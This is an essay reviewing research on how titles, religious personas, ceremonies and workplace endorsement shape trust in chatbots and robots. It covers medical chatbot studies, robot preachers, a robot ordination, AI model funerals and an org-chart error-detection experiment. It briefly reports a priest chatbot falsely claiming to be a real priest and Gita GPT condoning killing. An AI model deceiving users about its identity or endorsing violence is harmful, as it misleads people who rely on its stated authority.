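The title "doctor" tends to raise trust, but people using a chatbot with that title also know it is AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this combination with 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional patient asked about cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing her eggs. The advice supposedly came from a licensed nurse, ChatGPT, or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data.

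| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort. The human nurse did best on every measure. Despite its professional title and claim of special training, the AI nurse did not differ significantly from ChatGPT on any measure. However, ChatGPT's fame may have made up for its lack of a title. Comparing the AI nurse with an equally unfamiliar, untitled chatbot would have better isolated the title's effect.

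Whether the advice matched common sense made about as much difference as who gave it. Expected advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, averaged 3.46 for credibility, while surprising but accurate advice averaged 3.12. The human nurse's advantage was no larger for surprising advice, where a title might help most because people have to rely on the speaker's standing.

People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18). Landrum and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to these people because it is outside medicine's hierarchies, professional guilds and regulators. If so, they are drawn to the AI nurse partly by its lack of safeguards, which ought to make patients wary. But ChatGPT is also outside those institutions, and sceptics did not rate it as more competent. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding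 needs to be replicated.

In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design…*, a study on breast cancer screening, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) showed 494 Black American women an animation of a scripted chatbot. Some saw it as "Dr. Ebony", a primary care doctor, and others as Ebony, a breast cancer survivor. A control version had no name, picture or first-person language.

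On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.71 for the doctor, 3.68 for the survivor and about 3.53 for the control. The difference between the doctor and the control was only just significant, and an overall test across the five versions of the chatbot was not significant. Since the doctor scored only 0.03 higher than the survivor, most of the small gain seems to come from having a persona rather than from the medical title. Women who saw the doctor were somewhat more inclined to use the chatbot to book a mammogram than those who saw the survivor (3.72 against 3.48), but the researchers did not record actual bookings.

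Participants' comments suggest that a title and a name can work against each other. Eleven women in the doctor groups called the name Ebony stereotypical, patronising or otherwise inappropriate, compared with five in the survivor groups. One said that "Dr. Melissa" would have worked just as well. Others objected to a chatbot claiming that a mammogram had saved its life, but nobody seems to have objected in the same way to one claiming to be a doctor, perhaps because a chatbot can give medical information but cannot have had cancer.

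A title may also raise people's expectations of a chatbot without making them choose it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked 148 students to imagine messaging either a "coach/counselor" bot or a "friend/companion" bot about a personal problem. The students expected the counsellor to be professional and reliable and the friend to be warm, but the descriptions had largely told them to expect this. When they ranked the two bots against an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT, only a minority put the counsellor first.

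### Ratings and advice that people follow

These experiments on titled chatbots measured opinions and intentions. The closest measure of behaviour in the medical label studies comes from Reis and colleagues, who let people save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. People said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice, but they saved the link to the AI service about as often as the link to the doctor's (18.5% versus 19.3%). Saving a link shows curiosity about a service, which is weak evidence that someone would act on its medical advice.

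In the donation experiment, participants reported much more trust in the AI than in the human advisers, but their donations did not differ significantly. They decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and gave an average of £25.80 after the AI's advice, £28.30 after a human's and £30.40 after none. However, when the advisers suggested an amount, the AI and the humans both suggested about £36, so greater trust in the AI could hardly have moved donations in a different direction.

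A test of how a title affects reliance has to include wrong advice that people might accept. An experimenter could call a chatbot "Dr" for half its users, plant the same errors in its medical advice to both groups, and count how often people act on them. Adding some questions about tax would help explain any difference. If the title made people accept more wrong answers only about medicine, they would be treating it as evidence of expertise, whereas if they also accepted more wrong answers about tax, they would be deferring to status.

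### Speaking as Jesus or Krishna

For believers, a sacred name such as "Krishna" acts as a title, because it identifies the speaker and is also their reason to listen. No board trains or licenses the holder of such a name, and a developer who gives it to an AI claims far more authority than a credential would confer. Unlike most patients, though, believers have some protection because they can check the answers against a text.

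*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) reports that a 31-year-old man complained about AI-generated videos in which Krishna says things that are not in the Bhagavad Gita. Participants worried more when AI made a god speak or guide people than when it only produced an image. They feared that a realistic voice would give spiritual authority to invented words, whereas Gell expected speech to make people revere an idol less. Since the participants had noticed the invention themselves, they feared its effect on other people.

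*God(bots) and Authority* (Davis, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) describes three overlapping ways in which developers present religious chatbots. Its preliminary findings come from a search of the web and two app stores that combined "AI" with 32 terms, such as the names of religions, religious figures and sacred texts. Developers present an *assistant* as a tool, an *avatar* as a mentor who embodies a particular religious figure, and an *angel* as a being with access to higher knowledge. All three could answer a question about forgiveness with the same Bible verse, but the assistant would offer it as a search result, the avatar as advice from Saint Paul, and the angel as a divine message.

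Davis and colleagues say a chatbot's presentation may influence how much spiritual authority users see in it, but they studied only what developers offer and have not tested how users respond. Their distinction between trust and faith would help with such a test. They define faith as a deeply rooted confidence that is central to a person's worldview and not easily shaken. Someone who merely trusted a Jesus chatbot should trust it less after noticing that it gave a false quotation, while someone with faith in it might look for a hidden meaning.

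People ask religious chatbots serious questions. QuranGPT, which a 20-year-old student in Kolkata launched in 2023, has had hundreds of thousands of users, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* Its creator, Raihan Khan, saw some of their questions during an update, including "Can I beat my wife?" The chatbot urged discussion and nonviolence. Gita GPT has given worse answers, condoning killing to protect one's dharma, or duty, and citing the Bhagavad Gita.

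People will ask a chatbot religious questions even if it has no sacred persona. QuranGPT, for example, is named after a book and does not speak as God or a prophet. Their willingness to ask fits Keane and Shapiro's comparison of chatbots with oracles, but people who ask a question may not obey the answer. Some may ask because they are too ashamed to ask an imam, and others to see what the chatbot will say.

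A religious setting may also affect more than whether people believe an AI's answers. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant said that adding a religious meaning made an AI's observation of their personal life "feel less intrusive". Others worried that AI could come between the user and God, or could steer prayers in a "cult-like" direction. Researchers studying trust can easily miss the first reaction, because a person may reveal more to a religious chatbot without trusting its advice more.

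### Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released an app with an animated priest called Father Justin, who had a grey beard and a clerical collar. The group's IT director, Chris Costello, said the character had an "authoritative yet approachable" manner and honoured real priests, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Costello was also confident that users would not mistake the character for a human.

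Church Times' *Avatar priest 'unfrocked' after online blunders* (2024) reports that the group had tested the app for six months, but users soon complained that the priest was heretical and simulated sacraments, including confession. The chatbot also told Futurism that it was a real priest. On 24 April the group's president, Christopher Check, announced that the character would be "just 'Justin'". Check would not say that the group had laicised him, "because he never was a real priest", America Magazine (2024) reported. Justin returned with the same beard as a "lay theologian" in business-casual clothes.

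Catholic Answers dropped the title within days of the launch and kept the chatbot, so the title was evidently separate from the system. Losing a title therefore means much less for a chatbot than for a person. A priest whom the Church removes from the clergy may no longer hear confessions except in an emergency, and usually loses his job. Justin lost only the title and the costume, and continued to answer questions about doctrine.

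The title also seems to have made some of the errors worse. People may be less forgiving of a muddled answer about baptism from a priest than from a search tool, because they expect a priest to know. The title probably also encouraged requests for absolution, since few people would ask a lay theologian for it. More accurate answers would not have solved that problem, because the sacrament would have been invalid even if the chatbot had recited the rite perfectly.

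The Father Justin episode does not show that a sacred title makes people trust a machine too much, or that they see through it at once. In The Lamp's *Electric Priest*, a writer who talked to the chatbot for about two hours says that most people who used it, including the writer, were more interested in testing it than in learning about Catholicism. The people who complained also knew what a priest may and may not do. Anyone who sincerely believed the chatbot had forgiven their sins would have had no reason to complain.

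Nobody has published figures on how often people accepted wrong answers from the chatbot before and after Catholic Answers changed its name from Father Justin to Justin. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because the publicity probably changed who was using the app, and Catholic Answers may have changed the chatbot's instructions when it changed the character's clothes.

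## Ceremonies that present a machine as a person

People usually receive titles such as "Doctor" or "Father" at a ceremony. After a student crosses a stage or a bishop lays his hands on a deacon, others address that person differently. Catholic Answers gave its chatbot a priest's title without a ceremony. Some temples have given robots a part in ceremonies, and some users have held their own ceremonies for chatbots.

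### How a ceremony changes what something counts as

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), pointed out that some sentences perform an act instead of describing one. A registrar who says "I now pronounce you married" is making a marriage, not reporting it. Austin called such sentences *performative utterances*. They are neither true nor false, but they can fail, and Austin set out six conditions for success. A wedding shows how each can go wrong:

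| Condition | How a wedding could fail it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted procedure with this effect exists | The couple share a biscuit and declare that this marries them | No marriage |
| The people and circumstances suit the procedure | The groom already has a wife | No marriage |
| Everyone carries out the procedure correctly | The registrar reads out another couple's names | No marriage |
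| Everyone carries it out completely | The bride never answers | No marriage |
| Participants have the thoughts and intentions it calls for | The groom plans to leave within a week | A marriage, but an insincere one |
| Participants act accordingly afterwards | The groom leaves | A marriage, but a broken promise |

Austin also considered ceremonies with the wrong kind of participant. Saying "I appoint you" to a horse fails to appoint it. In a satirical novel by Anatole France, a saint baptises penguins. Austin asked whether the baptism was void because penguins are unsuitable or because no procedure exists for baptising anything but humans. A robot that takes religious vows raises the same question.

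In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle gave a general formula for what such acts produce: *X counts as Y in context C*. For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as a ten-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Searle also imagined a tribe whose wall, once impossible to climb, crumbles until only a line of stones remains. The stones still keep people out, but only as long as everyone recognises them as a boundary.

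In "Rites of Institution" (1982), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that a ceremony's most important effect is to separate the people who can undergo it from those who never will. Circumcision, in his account, separates men from women more than it separates a boy's childhood from his manhood. A welcome party for ALEX-3 would likewise set it apart from software that gets no such party, such as a spellchecker. Bourdieu also thought that a ceremony changes the person at its centre, since a new knight feels obliged to behave like one. Software has no known equivalent of that feeling, but a developer could change its output by writing the new rank into the system prompt.

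A ceremony can therefore give a machine a status but not an ability. ALEX-3 counts as a member of the finance department if the firm accepts it as one, but that acceptance doesn't enable it to spot a mistake in a budget. The status may carry powers, such as permission to approve invoices, so a ceremony can make a machine's errors more harmful without changing how often they occur.

### Painting a statue's eyes

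People held ceremonies to turn objects into persons long before robots existed. In a Sri Lankan rite that Richard Gombrich, a scholar of Buddhism, described in 1966, a craftsman completes a statue of the Buddha by painting in its eyes. He works at an auspicious hour in a closed temple, with only his fellow craftsmen present, because people consider the statue's first gaze dangerous. He paints over his shoulder with his back to the statue, using a mirror. The others then lead him out blindfolded, and when they uncover his eyes, he first looks at an object that he symbolically destroys with a sword.

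Robert Knox, an English sailor held captive on Ceylon for almost twenty years, reported in 1681 that workmen threw a religious image around the shop like any other lump of metal until it had eyes. People then carried it with great ceremony to a shrine built for it. Worshippers at such shrines bring flowers, lamps and food.

Painting a statue's eyes changes how people behave towards it, although the statue still cannot see. People don't have to believe that the eyes work for this to happen. In Sri Lanka, people make offerings to the Buddha even though orthodox doctrine holds that he has passed beyond the reach of any offering. Gell's point about practice and belief applies here too, so asking worshippers whether the statue can see would be a poor way to find out what the ceremony had done.

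### Ritual and a glass of juice

Psychologists have tested whether ritual can change the status of an object that nobody holds sacred. In *Adopting the ritual stance*, Kapitány and Nielsen (2015) showed 474 adults videos of a man pouring drinks. In the ritual version, he might wave a cloth at a glass without touching it, then lift the glass with both hands and bow to it. In the ordinary version, he wiped the glass with the cloth and inspected it. Some viewers also read that the actions came from an established ceremony in Gabon, Fiji or Ecuador.

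When the man singled out one glass, the ritual made viewers more likely to call a drink special, but not more likely to say that the drinks differed. Across the arrangements of glasses, the odds of calling a drink special were 1.8 to 2.7 times as high after ritual actions as after ordinary ones. Reading about a ceremony multiplied the odds by 1.5 to 2.3. Viewers who saw the ritual were also more likely to choose the treated drink every time, but this preference disappeared when the man performed the ritual over two of three glasses. Being singled out may therefore matter as well as the ritual.

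In a second experiment, 353 people saw the same videos, but any accompanying text described the actions as Satanic, Voodoo or Wiccan. They still tended to call the treated drink special and to choose it when it was the only one singled out. The descriptions did not significantly deter them.

Kapitány and Nielsen attribute these effects to *causal opacity*, meaning that viewers could not see how the actions might physically achieve anything, so they looked for a social meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that the man showed he considered the glass special by bowing to it, and viewers just reported his opinion. The researchers did not define "special" or ask viewers whether the special drink was safer or better quality.

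The choice of drink is only weak evidence about chatbots because viewers had nothing else to base it on, whereas people who use a chatbot every day can see how well it works. A ceremony might have more influence on whether they think it proper to check the chatbot's work than on how accurate they think it is. *Ritualized Objects*, a report on a later experiment with 101 adults, gives the example of a gold band that becomes a wedding ring, after which treating it as an ordinary object is inappropriate. Staff who applauded ALEX-3 at its welcome party might feel that checking every line of its work was rude, even if they thought it no more accurate than before.

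### Robot preachers

The robot Mindar has preached since 2019 at Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. It represents Kannon, the Buddhist figure of mercy, and delivers a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra with sound and visual effects. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, surveyed visitors as they left either Mindar's hall or a nearby building where a human preached. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, then worth about $8, and could donate any part of it to the temple.

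The analysis covered 398 visitors. Of those who had heard the human preacher, 80% made a donation, compared with 68% of those who had heard the robot Mindar. Visitors also rated the human as more credible (3.51 against 3.12 on a five-point scale). But the researchers did not assign people to a preacher, and the two audiences differed. For example, 62% of the human's listeners believed in God, compared with 39% of Mindar's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but the sermons also differed.

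A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, removed some of these problems. A robot or a human delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*, and the researchers chose at random which days each would preach. Of the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot gave about 27% less of their five-dollar payment than those who heard the human. They also rated the preacher 1.15 points lower for credibility on a five-point scale, and the temple 0.80 points lower. The study lasted only two weeks, so chance differences between a few days could have affected the results more than the number of visitors suggests.

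In the third study, 274 Christians read the same sermon online. One of the researchers had written it, but the researchers told some readers that the author was a preacher and others that it was an AI program. The readers imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and to Christianity. The average rating was 6.41 out of 10 in the preacher group and 5.41 in the AI group.

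Jackson and colleagues explain these results with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of *credibility-enhancing displays*. Someone who says a mushroom is safe becomes more convincing by eating it, because eating it would be foolish if they were lying. In the same way, a priest who gives up marriage or wealth shows that he believes what he preaches. A robot can recite the same words, but it has no marriage or wealth to give up, and people doubt that it believes anything.

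The third study supports part of this explanation. Readers attributed much less mind to the supposed AI author than to the supposed preacher (3.28 versus 8.57 out of 10), and those who attributed less mind also found the author less credible. But readers found the AI much less likeable too, and likeability also helped predict commitment. None of the studies varied or measured sacrifice. To test the theory directly, researchers could include a human preacher who had visibly given up nothing. If sacrifice explains the difference, that preacher should do little better than the robot.

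*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) reports that the temple's head monk, however, saw Mindar as the latest form of Buddhist statuary, which he felt Buddhists had failed to update for about two thousand years. People don't expect a statue to make sacrifices, but the survey at Kodai-ji included questions about whether "the robot priest" was a good role model and believed its own sermon, which invited visitors to compare Mindar with a priest rather than a statue.

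All three studies compared a machine with a human in the same role. None compared a robot in a religious role with the same robot outside it, so they do not establish whether the role increased people's trust in the machine. They show that a ritual role does not make a machine as credible as the humans who usually fill it. The Singapore result also suggests that the institution may lose credibility by using the machine, much as some dental patients were less willing to return to a dentist who used an AI-generated video.

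### A robot takes Buddhist vows

On 6 May 2026 the Jogye Order of Korean Buddhism held an ordination ceremony at its temple in central Seoul for a 130-centimetre humanoid robot. Asia Business Daily reported that the robot, a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, received the Dharma name Gabi and an ordination certificate. TechNode's *South Korean temple ordains China's Unitree G1 humanoid robot* (2026) reports that it wore robes and 108 prayer beads, and that stickers replaced the small burn on the arm that is part of the rite. During the ceremony the robot answered, "I am willing to take refuge."

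Khaosod English's *South Korean temple ordains humanoid robot monk* (2026) calls the robot a monk in its headline, but the article explains that it became a lay follower and not a fully ordained monk. Smithsonian magazine's *Meet ‘Gabi,’ the Robot That Just Became a Monk* also calls it a monk in the headline. Most people learn about a ceremony from the news, so they may think the robot has a higher status than the temple gave it.

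The Order partly answered Austin's question about the penguins by adapting the procedure. Lay Buddhists promise not to kill, steal, commit sexual misconduct, lie or take intoxicants. The Order told Gabi not to harm life, damage objects, defy humans, deceive or overcharge its battery. These changes did not address Austin's condition about intentions. A human who takes the vows insincerely has still taken them, so a lack of intention does not necessarily make the ceremony void. But something that cannot intend anything may be the wrong kind of participant, like Austin's horse.

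The robot's promise not to deceive shows how a ceremony could mislead people. Someone who heard it might take the robot's statements more seriously, but the vow would make the robot more truthful only if engineers also changed its software, which they could do without a vow. The ceremony would have worked just as well with a recording of the words "I am willing to take refuge" as with an answer the robot composed.

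The published comments give little evidence of whether anyone believed the robot Gabi had become a Buddhist in the way a person does. Hong Min-suk, a manager quoted in Smithsonian magazine, spoke about robots collaborating with humans in the future, not about Gabi's mind or soul. The reports also contain no measurements of whether worshippers trusted the robot more afterwards.

A robot can also advise worshippers without taking vows. In February 2026, at a temple in Kyoto, Kyoto University introduced Buddharoid, a robot monk that answers questions about Buddhist teaching. Nation Thailand's *Japan unveils “Buddharoid”, an AI robot monk answering Dharma questions* (2026) describes its software as an extension of ChatGPT trained intensively on Buddhist scriptures, but does not mention an ordination. Worshippers are more likely to act on Buddharoid's advice than on anything Gabi said at the ceremony,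 so Buddharoid would be a better subject for an experiment on whether ordination increases reliance.

### Funerals for robot dogs

Japanese temples held funerals for robots years before Gabi's ordination, which TechNode called possibly the first religious ritual to involve a robot. Sony sold its AIBO robot dog from 1999 to 2006 and later stopped repairing it. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, founded a repair company, A-Fun, which needed parts from robots beyond repair. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reports that A-Fun asked Bungen Oi, a priest at Kofuku-ji temple east of Tokyo, to honour these "organ donors" before staff took them apart. The first funeral, in 2015, was for 17 robots.

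White and Katsuno describe the spring 2018 service, where 109 robots lay in rows on an altar covered in white linen. Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra and moved along the rows with prayer beads to release the robots' spirits from their bodies. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra. Staff from A-Fun, who outnumbered the owners in the audience of about fifty, then packed the dogs into boxes.

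The organisers said the dogs had souls, but they meant different things by it. "All things have a bit of soul," Oi told a reporter in The Jakarta Post's *Fido funeral* (2018). On this view, a robot dog is no more special than a sewing needle, and Japanese temples have held memorial services for worn-out needles for centuries. Norimatsu said he wanted to return the souls to the owners and make each robot "a machine", so that his company could use the parts. The funeral thus treated the dog as something like a person in order to end that status, so that taking out a motor would no longer feel like cutting up a pet.

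White and Katsuno argue that asking whether people really believed the robots were alive misses much of what was happening. The priest joked constantly and enjoyed the contradiction of a living machine more than he wanted to resolve it. A technology consultant who owned companion robots said he thought his possessions had spirits because he wanted to think so. Someone can say this and still expect the robot to do only what an ordinary machine can.

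The owners had become attached to their robot dogs over years of living with them, before the funeral took place. They had dressed them, watched them learn and described the dogs' faults to the repairers as "aching joints". One owner wrote of feeling relieved that someone would say a prayer for the robot. The funeral expressed this attachment and helped some owners to let go.

It may still have encouraged new attachments among people who were not there. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the ceremonies and their publicity contributed to Sony's decision to release a new model in 2018. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is reasonable because pictures of mourners show a manufacturer that customers can love its product.

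### Mourning a language model

On 21 July 2025 the AI company Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its older language models. Robison (2025), in *Claude Fans Threw a Funeral for Anthropic's Retired AI Model*, reported that more than 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse less than two weeks later. A mannequin representing the model lay on a stage, surrounded by flowers, feathers and a bottle of ranch dressing. After the eulogies, the organisers held a "necromantic resurrection ritual" with hymns and AI-generated chanting in something like Latin. One of them announced online that the ritual had worked, but the model remained unavailable, since only Anthropic could restart it.

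One organiser told the crowd, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet." Claude had convinced her to leave college and move to San Francisco when she was undecided, so she had relied on a chatbot for one of the biggest decisions of her life long before anyone held a ceremony for it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that the mourners also missed Claude 3's voice, an attachment that could only have come from using it.

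Robison concludes that such devotion makes sense only if fans believe that something in the machine is alive, but the eulogies do not establish this, since people can mourn a closed café or a cancelled television series without thinking it was alive. The ranch dressing also suggests that some guests came for the joke. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who presumably knew how language models work, also attended.

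Some mourners reject the comparison with death. *In remembrance of Sonnet 3.6*, a tribute to another Claude model on the forum LessWrong, compares the model's shutdown to an easily reversed coma, because it can be run again. The writer is attached to the model despite having a fairly technical view of what retirement involves.

Anthropic has since introduced its own formal process for retiring models. It promised to preserve their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to hold "retirement interviews" about each model's view of its retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interviews, the model produced statements about wanting to keep writing, and the company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays.

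Preserving the weights is a practical measure, but the interview is harder to classify. Anthropic cites possible risks to the welfare of the models, and asking a model questions might be a sensible precaution if nobody knows whether it has interests. But an interview also presents the model as a retiring employee with wishes. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports critics' concern that philosophical caution and marketing are becoming hard to distinguish. Whatever the motive, a company can present its model this way to all its users, while the warehouse funeral was mostly for people who were already fans.

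### Naming and "awakening" a chatbot

Some users hold small ceremonies alone. They ask a chatbot to choose its own name, or tell it that it is free to wake up and speak as its true self, then treat its reply as the first words of a new being. These ceremonies meet few of Austin's conditions, since no community has agreed on a procedure or on who may perform it. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* describes a lack of inherited customs, which fits this improvisation.

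A chatbot's next reply depends on the words of its awakening ceremony, whereas a statue stays the same after its eyes are painted. A user who writes "You are awake now, tell me your name" has given the model an instruction, and it will often produce what a newly awakened character might say in a story. The user may see this as proof that the awakening worked. They could learn how little the reply proves by asking the same model, in a new conversation, to play a character who has not woken up, but someone in the middle of a moving exchange is unlikely to try it.

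Of these ceremonies, naming and awakening are the most likely to create attachment, because they can happen early in a relationship. The user chooses the moment and may help choose the name, so the sense of ownership that Stoner and colleagues describe could also contribute. But people who try to awaken a chatbot probably already suspect that there is something to awaken, so a study that found stronger attachment among them would not show whether the ceremony caused it.

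### The experiment nobody has run

No randomised experiment appears to have tested whether a ceremony makes people trust a chatbot more or accept more of its wrong answers. Researchers could randomly assign the employees of a large firm to three groups that use the same assistant for the same work. One group would attend a short ceremony in which a manager announces the assistant's name and role and welcomes it to the team. Another would read the same name and role in an email, and the third would only get access to the software. The researchers would plant errors in the assistant's answers and count how many each group accepted.

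The email matters because a ceremony also shows people that their employer approves of the assistant. If the ceremony and the email increased acceptance of errors equally, the name, the role or the employer's approval would be enough to explain the increase without any added effect from the ceremony itself.

If people accept 50% of the wrong answers after the email and 55% after the ceremony, the experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes each person sees one wrong answer, and showing each person several would reduce the number. Asking about attachment before the ceremony and again a month later would help show whether the ceremony created a bond or gave people an occasion to express one they already had.

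## Endorsement by employers, governments and developers

An employer can endorse an AI system just by adding it to the organisational chart. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why such a formality might matter. They argued that organisations adopt departments, job titles and procedures partly because people regard them as proper, whether or not they make the work more efficient. For example, a company that sends a sick worker to a licensed doctor has acted properly even if the treatment fails. Once a category is part of the formal structure, it seems legitimate and people tend to take it for granted.

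Meyer and Rowan also thought that organisations protect their formal structures by not inspecting them too closely, and that colleagues assume each other to be doing their jobs in good faith. They were writing about human staff, and mostly about how organisations win approval from outsiders. But if ALEX-3's post seems legitimate, its manager may make the same assumption and feel less need to check its budgets.

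### AI agents on the organisational chart

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said that their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. An agent is AI software that can take actions, such as scheduling a payment, as well as write replies. One logistics executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". Another manager's organisation calls its agent Kevin, and staff there ask why Kevin made a mistake, according to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

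About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment. They analysed the results of 813 managers, who each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets containing planted errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents had been drafted with an AI tool, others that ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

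Across the whole sample, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any main outcome. Managers found about 41 of every 100 errors under all three descriptions. The results were different for managers whose real employers already had AI agents on the chart. In the table below, the figures for the AI employee are the average for the tool plus the estimated effect of the AI employee description.

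| Outcome | No AI on chart: tool | No AI on chart: AI employee | AI on chart: tool | AI on chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, per 100 | 42 | 44 | 37 | 30 |
| Flagged passages that were real errors, per 100 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 62 |
| Managers who requested further review | 45% | 42% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers took themselves, of 100 points | 62 | 62 | 51 | 42 |
| Responsibility they gave the AI, of 100 points | 12 | 14 | 19 | 27 |

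In firms with AI on the organization chart, managers missed about 70 of every 100 errors when they thought ALEX-3 had written the documents, and 63 when they thought they had used a tool. They therefore found about 30 errors rather than 37, a 19% decline. Wiles and colleagues describe the decline as 16%, but that percentage refers to a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, which fell by 7 points from 44.

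Managers in these firms found fewer errors when ALEX-3 was described as an employee rather than a tool, but they did not raise fewer false alarms. For every 100 errors in the documents, they flagged roughly 53 passages under the tool description, 16 of them wrongly, and about 48 under the employee description, about 18 of them wrongly. Greater trust in ALEX-3 alone should have reduced both correct flags and false alarms. The managers seem to have read less attentively, although the evidence for the change in false alarms is weaker than the evidence for the missed errors.

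Almost every manager asked for another reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers also offered the choice with a reward and a penalty. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had found more. In firms with AI on the organization chart, describing the AI as an employee raised these requests by 22 percentage points, or 44%. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describing this as "passing the buck".

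This seems a little harsh, because a manager who has missed most of the errors ought to ask for help. The researchers also measured whether managers asked for another reviewer when they had done badly and declined one when they had done well. In firms with AI on the chart, the employee description improved this match by about 17 points, even though it made managers worse at finding errors.

The extra requests are more consistent with a weaker sense of responsibility than with greater trust in ALEX-3, and managers' confidence in signing off the documents did not rise. But the researchers did not report a direct rating of managers' trust in ALEX-3, so they cannot rule out a change in trust.

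### How much weight the result can bear

Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the descriptions, but they could not randomly assign managers to firms. They can therefore estimate how the employee description affected managers in firms with AI on the chart, but they can't show that the chart was the reason. Those firms were larger and more likely to call AI a teammate (51% against 24% elsewhere), and more of their managers were below director level (43% against 30%). The researchers checked whether daily AI use, firm size or working in the technology industry explained the pattern, and found that none did. They did not report the same check for seniority, and junior managers may be more used to having someone else approve their work.

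The group was also small. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on their charts, only about 60 saw each description. The employee description reduced the combined accuracy score by 8 points more in these firms than in the others, but the margin of error gives a range of about 1 to 16 points. The researchers' explanation depends on responsibility having moved from manager to machine, and the evidence for that is weaker still, because the difference between the two kinds of firm was significant only at the 10% level.

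The researchers also compared the two kinds of firm on about two dozen outcomes, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance. Four were significant at the usual 5% level, but these overlap, since two measure accuracy and two concern requests for review. The researchers registered their outcomes in advance, but they do not say in the draft whether they also registered the split between firms.

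The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves, while ALEX-3 had been in the job for six months and had drafted them itself. People might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a colleague with a track record, but managers checked the human Alex's work no less carefully than the tool's, even though Alex had also been there for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart. In firms with AI on the chart, managers found slightly more of Alex's errors than the tool's, but the difference was not significant.

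These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with a new subtitle and the same 16% decline. HCAMag adds that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. But a manager who trusted the employer's judgement in this way would have little reason to ask for a second reviewer, so a weaker sense of responsibility fits the results better.

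Much of the press coverage does not mention that the result comes from a subgroup. In *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, published in MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell (2026) wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee, as if this applied to everyone in the study. The same figure appears in a summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues. It is close to the 19% fall in the number of errors people found, so it probably refers to that measure. Rogelberg also reported in *Fortune* that people assigned an AI employee became more worried about losing their jobs. The March draft contains no such effect. In its survey, managers whose leaders call AI a teammate worry more about their jobs, but this is a correlation.

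Three of the draft's four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. In the institute's summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that the challenge is how to integrate agents, not whether to adopt them. Companies hire consultants to solve that kind of problem. An unflattering result about AI employees does not obviously promote the firm's services, but a replication by people with nothing to sell would make it more convincing.

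### Sharing the blame with a machine

Other research suggests that people can assign more responsibility for a mistake to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine that a bank's lending team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Across four studies, participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the partner was an AI, whether they were judging someone else or imagining they were the human on the team.

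Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. People assumed that the AI worked within limits set by others, while the human could question or override it. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not vary autonomy, so something else could explain the association. In the first study, people with an AI partner took 48 points on average, but their answers varied much more than those of people with a human partner.

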